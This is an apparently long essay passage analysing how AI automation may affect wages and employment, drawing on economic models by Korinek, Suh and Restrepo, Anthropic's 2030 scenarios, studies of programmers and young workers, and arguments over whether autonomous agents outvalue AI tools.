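Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to pay on the way to full automation. They break work into very small mental tasks, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more demanding tasks. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

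Here is a simple case of their model, with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 (a number below 1 means that tasks complement each other). If machines can do a fraction a of all tasks, then up to the point where people stop being scarce:

output = 1 ÷ (a²/10 + (1 − a)²)

wage = (output × (1 − a))²

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
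|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first people are scarce and machines are plentiful. Each task that machines take over frees people for the remaining tasks, which limit the whole economy's output, so output and pay both rise. Later, people crowd into too few remaining tasks, and pay falls while output is still growing. Once machines can do 91% of tasks, there are more than enough people for the rest. Some people go back to work that machines also do, and everyone is paid what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. By then the wage is back where it started, although output is eleven times higher and 9% of tasks may still need a person.

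Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where tasks are harder to substitute, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

Investment can postpone the drop in pay, because a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulations, long-run wages grow by 2% a year if AI takes over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, by 18% if it takes over 9%, and by only 8% if it takes over 14%. If AI takes over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. These figures aren't forecasts, since they come from a simple model with round numbers as inputs, but they do imply that faster automation can help wages only up to a point.

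What happens to wages depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there are always harder tasks, and enough of them, wages can rise forever. If the brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks people can, which implies such a limit.

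New tasks don't get around this, because in their view a new job only recombines old mental functions. Writing prompts for chatbots was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what one wanted, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

In their simulation of full automation after 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation is reached. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse in this case too, but start recovering around year nine, once investment has caught up. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek notes that if automation moves too quickly, wages may decline "even if full automation is never reached". So very rapid progress in tools could cut pay even without AGI.

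The collapse in wages need not be permanent. If AI also automates research, better technology makes an hour of work more productive whether a person or a machine does it, and wages can start growing again. Scarce land or minerals limit that growth. When Korinek and Suh assume that such inputs receive a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even in their most gradual scenario, in which some tasks always need people. They don't combine the two effects in one model, so their results don't show where pay would eventually settle.

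In the 20-year scenario, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely until about year 14 and then slows it down. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. This supports the view that holding back full automation protects pay, but contradicts the view that it sacrifices little output, at least if the restriction lasts.

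### Essential and inessential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo looks further ahead, to an economy with AGI and an ever-growing supply of computing. He developed the task-based model with Acemoglu and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless more of it gets done or its price soars. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods, advancing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning people value it but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples are hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

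In this economy, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Restrepo argues that comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of this work for people, because computing keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. If people made all the deliveries, for example, deliveries would eventually hold back the rest of the economy, and it would become worthwhile to move some computing into them.

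Pay then settles at a level that depends on how much computing a worker saves:

hourly wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to do an hour of the person's work

If it takes 50 units of computing to replace an hour of a therapist's work, and a unit is worth 40 cents, the therapist earns $20 an hour. This is the wage ceiling again, but in Restrepo's model it stops falling, because he assumes a limit to how efficient AI software can become and the value of a unit settles above zero. In the bookkeeper's table, c keeps halving indefinitely. How low pay falls depends heavily on which assumption is more realistic.

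Some supplementary work may never be automated, which Fortune (2026) reported as most human work not being important enough to bother replacing. In Restrepo's model, people keep doing this work because so many are available that their pay is below the cost of the computing needed to replace them. The work can provide a steady job, but its pay does not rise with the economy.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero, because computing grows without limit and the contribution of human work doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, and might eventually reach 10^54. He puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. On these figures, eight billion people still have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the world's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match the human total in 13 to 23 years. Labour's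 share could then be at most half, and after seven more doublings it would be below 1%. This assumes that replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, but it could take far more or far less.

Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of pay than about its share of income. He argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If that were more than they earned in the AGI economy, someone could profit by setting up such a zone. In a competitive market, total pay therefore can't fall below its old level.

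The argument is about workers as a group, and many individuals could still lose. It also assumes that computing and labour are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needed land or energy, it would have to compete for them with a much richer economy outside.

I think the bigger problem with using Restrepo's result to decide whether to forgo AGI is that he compares AGI with an economy that has no AI computing at all. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 1.0 both with no automation and after full automation, so workers lose nothing by his test. But the wage is 4.7 when machines can do 70% of tasks, so an economy that kept its tools and stopped there would pay workers far more than one with AGI.

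Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, also doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They add that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay people less than their work is worth.

Pay during the transition also depends on what limits AI progress. If computing is scarce, Restrepo finds that AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, pay in an occupation can drop as soon as AI learns the last task that only people could do. Until then, people who can do that task may earn a large premium, which a lasting ban on AGI would in effect preserve.

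### What could keep pay up

Customers may want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work society might reserve for people even if machines could do it.

A preference for services provided by humans could sustain high wages if people spent enough on those services. Suppose workers now receive $60 of every $100 of national income. If output grows tenfold and people spend a tenth of it on services that only humans can provide, those services bring in $100, more than the $60 workers receive now. If people spend only a twentieth, the services bring in $50. The gains might also be very uneven, since few people can be professional athletes.

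Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether many patients would still insist on a human. People still watch human chess players, though computers are much stronger, so the preference probably varies by service.

Physical shortages can help or hurt workers. A shortage of chips makes computing expensive, which raises the wage ceiling. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013, and they doubt that computing can keep growing as it has. A shortage of land or energy is worse for workers because they need both to live and to produce anything.

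Adoption could also be slow. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study's estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate applies mainly to specialised systems that each firm has to build and maintain, because a general-purpose agent rented by the hour avoids much of that cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the broadcaster NPR (2026) that AI would get "really, really good" but spread more slowly than people think.

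Slow adoption delays the ceiling without removing it, whereas a lasting preference for human work could remove it for some jobs.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The models above describe possible end states. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead traces three scenarios for the US economy to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The paper was written at Anthropic, which sells AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

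The model multiplies a few assumptions together. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it in 40% of the instances of those tasks, so AI does or assists with 12% of all work. The model then calculates how much cheaper that work becomes, how much of it shifts from people to AI, and how quickly displaced workers find other work. It separates cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, from all others, and leaves out advances in robotics.

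| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of AI use that assists the worker | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
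| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

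In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by more than 15% a year by 2030. Workers' total earnings are only 0.5% higher than they would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. NPR reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in this scenario, and that fewer than half of them find new ones.

Electricians and nurses' aides do very well, because AI can't do their work but makes the rest of the economy more productive. Their gains depend on leaving robots out of the analysis. Even the extreme scenario falls well short of AGI, since people still do most of the economy's work. Its higher average wage is therefore not evidence that pay would survive full automation.

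The wage results also depend on how easily the economy can add data centres and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% below the no-AI path if capital is slow to respond and 30% above it if capital is unlimited at the usual rate of return. Faster pay cuts would keep more people employed. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would end up 42% lower, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

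According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, outside economists who read a draft disagreed about much of this. Some questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* put labour's actual share of US income at a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, well below the model's starting point of 60%. The two figures probably use different definitions, so the projected changes are more informative than the levels.

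To compare assistance with replacement, we can apply the model to the extreme scenario, ignoring AI's small effect on research and assuming that displaced workers find new jobs at once. If 90% of AI use replaces workers, the model gives a GDP about 43% above the no-AI path and an average wage 6% to 7% above it. If all AI use assists workers instead, GDP is about 21% higher and the average wage about 19% higher. Replacement roughly doubles the gain in output because it draws in more capital and frees people for other work, but workers receive much less of that gain.

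This comparison favours tools in one important respect, because Korinek and colleagues assume that AI makes a task cheaper by the same amount whether it replaces the worker or assists one. If waiting for a person to check the work slows the AI down, the gains in wages and GDP from assistance would be smaller.

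## What has AI done to workers so far?

AI has made many workers faster and has not caused widespread job losses in the United States. Since late 2022, though, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. Nearly all the evidence concerns tools and early agents, so it bears much more directly on Aguirre's claim that tools complement workers than on any claim about AGI.

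### Customer support

The best-known field study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers. The workers' employer gave them an AI assistant that read customers' messages and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some workers got it months before others, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

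The AI assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by about 15% on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, about 30% or more, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their answers got slightly worse. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it passed some of the best workers' knowledge on to newcomers. This helped the newcomers, but it also let the employer copy the veterans' know-how, which is the loss of leverage Brynjolfsson had warned about in his essay on the Turing Trap.

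The study covers one company and an early language model. It measures how workers performed in their existing jobs, not how many people the company later hired.

### Experienced programmers

Experienced programmers fared differently, at least at first. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers to work on mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

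Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they apparently thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with better tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

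| METR trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish by itself that AI saved time. METR (2026) believes that it probably did, and that the real saving was larger than the measured one, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

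A trial can miss a large effect if developers keep out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to two hours but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 32 of the 100 hours, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Agents also made time hard to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked and couldn't say how long the task had taken them.

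Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority work so quick that people start doing it. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks and not been worth the time.

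Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

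A fixed task avoids some of these difficulties, because participants can't choose what to submit. In a November pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone had AI, the pilot measures how quickly the tools are improving, not how much they help compared with working unaided.

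Taken together, the trials make it likely that AI now speeds up experienced programmers, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much. The 2025 slowdown no longer describes the technology well.

### More code, less extra software

Chen and Stratton (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but that the gains only partly carried over to software output and employment. They study 718 firms through 300 million records of work, such as code changes and calendar events. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton can compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

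With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks new code before the firm uses it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise describes developers who write much more code with AI but don't release new software at the same rate.

Time spent on code review can limit the gains from faster coding. Suppose a change to a program takes six hours to write and four to review. If AI halves the writing time, the total falls from ten hours to seven. If the new code is worse and needs five hours of review, the total is eight. The team then writes code twice as fast but completes only 25% more changes in the same number of hours.

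For the moment this makes people who can review code well more important, though only until AI can do the reviewing too.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Productivity studies mostly observe people who already have jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) instead examines who gets hired, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, as rated using GPT-4.

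Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. An exposed occupation that started with 100 young workers would now have 89, compared with 110 if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

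The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them than those in less exposed jobs. So the people affected may be graduates who didn't get an offer rather than workers who were dismissed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, learned through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Entry-level jobs have grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and jobs for older workers have grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Once the researchers account for education, the link between codified knowledge and slower entry-level growth is no longer statistically significant, but the link between tacit knowledge and faster growth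 for older workers holds up.

Customer support is among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen substantially, even though newcomers there gained the most from AI in the field study. These findings are compatible because, as with the tax preparers, a tool that lets each worker do more can reduce the number of workers an employer needs if customers don't want much more of the service.

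### What counts as automated use

If tools complement workers, the losses should be smaller where people use AI for help than where they hand the work over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the index, Anthropic has Claude sort anonymised conversations into five types, which Anthropic (2026) groups into automation and augmentation.

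| Type of conversation | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude edits an email, and the user asks for a more casual version | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude revise a report together | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on finished work | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

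In its June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user after the request. The boundary isn't sharp, since asking for a more casual email is not very different from revising a report together. The label also doesn't show how the conversation affects anyone's job. A conversation in which Claude explains algebra to a student counts as augmentation, for example, but the student may have stopped paying a tutor.

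On Claude's chat service, the split between augmentation and automation has moved back and forth. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) classified 56% of conversations as augmentation and 41% as automation in January 2025. By August automation was slightly ahead, 49% to 47%, and in November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%. New features for creating files and remembering earlier conversations may have encouraged people to collaborate more. The trade publication PPC Land reported augmentation at 53% in February 2026, barely changed from November.

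Businesses often use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to it. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automated, compared with about half of chats. The difference is largely due to software sending the requests. When a company's software sends Claude thousands of invoices overnight, for example, no person is there to discuss each one. Sales outreach and automated trading were among the API uses whose share at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026.

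The 77% is out of date because automation's share of API traffic fell sharply over the same months, but the fall may not mean that businesses were giving people a larger role. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to account for much of the traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests that the Index counts separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

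The choice of product also affects how much people delegate. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Anthropic rated the AI's autonomy as higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the overall difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of work, and the rest because they did different kinds of work. As users move from chatbots to agents, a stable split among chats will become a less reliable measure of how much work people delegate.

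### Where the losses are

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these classifications to estimate how employment changed in occupations with more automated use, more augmentative use and more use overall, considering all three together. They measure each in standard deviations, a unit of how far an occupation is from the average.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automated use. The association weakens steadily with age and is close to zero for people over 40. Augmentative use has no clear association with the employment of young workers, but each additional standard deviation is associated with growth about 2.4 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49 and about 1.5 points higher for those over 50. The results are similar with usage data from later releases of the Index.

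This is the best evidence that how people use a tool affects employment, and it partly supports Aguirre. But the gain for older workers is small compared with the loss for young ones, and augmentation at best leaves young workers unharmed.

The Index also matches conversations to tasks without identifying the user's occupation. If the owner of a small shop asks Claude to do the accounts, the conversation counts towards bookkeeping, even though no bookkeeper was involved. Much of the "automated use" of an occupation's tasks could therefore come from people who used to pay someone in that occupation, and it would reduce employment without any employer having adopted AI.

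### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. American rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that they could explain much of the pattern. Others point to remote work, which makes it harder to train junior staff, or to the disruption of education during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues check how much the gap shrinks when they compare occupations that are similar in these respects. The estimates below compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

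| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed group. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, this check relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and the rises of 2022 may have affected office work differently.

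Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation, since adjusting for it halves the estimate. If graduates' occupations are doing badly because AI is good at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If they are doing badly for other reasons, the adjustment is correct and the effect of AI is smaller, perhaps zero. The payroll data can't show which is the case.

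Morgan Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, which also complicates the case that AI caused the decline. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the pandemic boom, and had done so by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019, so something other than a return to normal must have caused them.

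The ADP sample may exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a much more representative Census Bureau survey, it was only 2 points, which was not statistically different from zero. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly for education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better in the survey, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights responses explain part of that difference.

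Other comparisons make AI look more likely to be the cause. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and by less in those that use it least. Census Bureau research by Lee Tucker, using government records, finds a similar pattern by age and industry. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen nonetheless decline to say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that AI is the cause, and their caution seems right. AI has plausibly reduced entry-level hiring in office work, but it has not been shown to have cut young people's jobs by 19% across the economy.

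### Pay, and the evidence from Denmark

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base salaries changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations, and for young and older workers. Pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed in exposed jobs, while starting pay grew slightly faster for older people newly hired into them. The figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are a large part of income in some of the most exposed jobs.

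Employers rarely cut salaries, so a fall in demand may show up in hiring first. Opposite effects on pay may also be cancelling out. Autor and Thompson argue that pay can rise when AI takes the easy tasks in a job and fall when it takes the expert ones. Appel and colleagues consider what would remain of various jobs without the tasks they observe Claude doing. Travel agents would lose complicated planning but keep ticket sales and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep contract negotiations.

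In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and accounting. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of these occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving only around 3% of their time, and little of that led to higher pay.

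Humlum and Vestergaard's evidence is stronger than the American payroll data in one respect, because they know which workers used chatbots and whose employers encouraged it. It is a weaker guide to the present, since their surveys ended before agents were widely used. Following people who already have jobs can also miss graduates who were never hired. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is misleading if the adopters take customers from the others, because AI then changes employment at both.

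The Danish result counts against strong versions of both the augmentation story and the replacement story. Two years after ChatGPT's release, a popular and fairly capable tool had not noticeably raised its users' pay or reduced how much work they had.

### How employers are adjusting

Use of AI is broad but often shallow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which nearly half of American workers used it. By February 2026, Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. A task counts even if most people in the occupation still do it themselves, so this figure doesn't mean that half of all workers had handed over a quarter of their work.

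Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, which matches the American payroll data. They also said the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. If so, studies that give people a chatbot but change nothing else will underestimate both the gains and the disruption. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, so they may be further along in adopting AI than most.

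Anthropic is further along. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Code output and closed sales per employee rose, and the same people produced more as they adopted new tools. Junior technical positions made up a smaller share of hiring, and managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical knowledge.

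Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they began building tools to monitor the agents instead. Reading less of the output makes sense for a busy employee, but it weakens the close human involvement Aguirre wants to preserve.

At one rapidly growing AI company, augmentation and reduced demand for beginners occurred together, in the same teams and with the same tools. But the company is a poor model for the whole economy, and it can hire fewer juniors per senior while still expanding.

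People who use AI heavily seem to expect something similar. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their activity in May and June 2026. Of these, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay. Yet more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60%. Regular Claude users are not representative of workers in general, and only 12% of this group were women.

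### Complements for whom?

The evidence so far that AI tools complement workers is strongest for experienced workers, who have kept their jobs, and many of whom get more done. It is weakest for people trying to enter the same occupations, where entry-level hiring has declined. AGI can't be the reason, since nobody has built it, and forgoing it would leave in place the kinds of AI that have accompanied the decline.

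People still have to assign work to today's AI tools, check it and take responsibility for it. The wage ceiling applies only once a machine can do the whole job, so stable total employment does not imply that AGI would be harmless.

Even if AI never matches experienced workers, the benefit to them may be hard to sustain, because people acquire tacit knowledge by doing junior work. If firms hire 19% fewer beginners for a decade, they will have fewer experienced people later, yet each firm can hope that another will do the training. The remaining experts would probably be better paid, but the young people who missed their first job would not share in the higher pay.

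## When is AI working alone worth more than a person using it?

A company that buys an AI tool also has to pay the person who uses it. If an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised, the company pays only for the agent. Suppose a shop spends $4,000 a month on bookkeeping. A tool that halves the bookkeeper's hours saves at most $2,000 a month, while an agent that does the whole job could save up to $4,000. An agent can also work through the night, and the shop can run ten copies of it when a tax deadline approaches.

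But the bookkeeper might have noticed that an invoice looked wrong. The agent is worth more than the tool only if the shop saves more on the bookkeeper's time than it loses through mistakes that nobody catches.

### Gwern's two arguments

The best-known case for agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2016. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would also carry out the action it scored best.

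Gwern first argues that agents are faster and cheaper because they don't wait for people. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, better software can at most double the speed of trading. Users also tend to want results more than advice. For instance, someone who asks for directions wants to get somewhere, preferably without having to drive.

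The second argument is that agents learn and reason better than tools. An AI that can choose actions can also choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results. Gwern adds that an agent should never be worse than a tool if it has learned when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose to just answer questions.

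The argument about learning has held up only in part. Language models learned most of what they know by predicting existing text, without acting on anything, so passive learning went further than the essay suggested it would. But developers have since improved those models by having them learn through trial and error, and have let them search the web and run programs while working out an answer, much as Gwern predicted.

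Medical diagnosis is a good example of a task where it helps to choose what information to gather. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), AI systems worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO, Microsoft software that guides a model through the process, diagnosed 79.9% correctly at an estimated $2,397 per case.

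None of this requires AI to act unsupervised in the outside world. A doctor could approve every test that MAI-DxO requests, and a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulation and then sell it as an adviser. Gwern's second argument is a good reason to build AI that has practised taking actions, but the case for letting it work unsupervised depends mostly on the first argument.

Gwern also uses "Tool AI" for software that only provides information, a much narrower category than Aguirre's. A warehouse robot that plans and drives its own route is an agent in Gwern's sense and a permitted tool in Aguirre's. Much of Gwern's essay therefore supports products that companies could keep selling without AGI.

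### A thousand rooms

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, make the economic argument in *The future of AI is already written* by comparing two ways to improve room cleaning. One is to give a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm for picking up rubbish. The other is to build a humanoid robot that cleans the room by itself. Every room still needs a person if only the tools improve, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers.

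This argument is right about scale, and it explains why a large hotel chain might pay far more for the robot. But autonomy is what removes the bottleneck, and a cleaning robot can be autonomous without knowing any law or chemistry. Robot vacuum cleaners already do part of the job unattended, and nobody would call them AGI. Barnett and colleagues extend the argument to virtually every job. Whether competition would force full automation is a separate question, but many different narrow machines could automate a great deal of work before anyone needed a general one.

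### The last tenth of the work

Gwern's trading example is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much one slow step limits a whole process. If a job used to take 100 hours and a person must still supply 10 of them, the job can't take less than 10 hours, however fast the AI does the rest. The speed-up can't exceed tenfold. More generally, if a person must supply a fraction h of the original time, and the AI does the remainder s times as fast:

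speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of the original time a person must supply | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | None |

Removing the person from a job speeds it up more when the AI is faster. If a person does 10% of a job, measured by how long it would take people without AI, and an AI does the rest, then having the AI do it all roughly doubles the speed if the AI is 10 times as fast as people, but multiplies it by about 11 if the AI is 100 times as fast.

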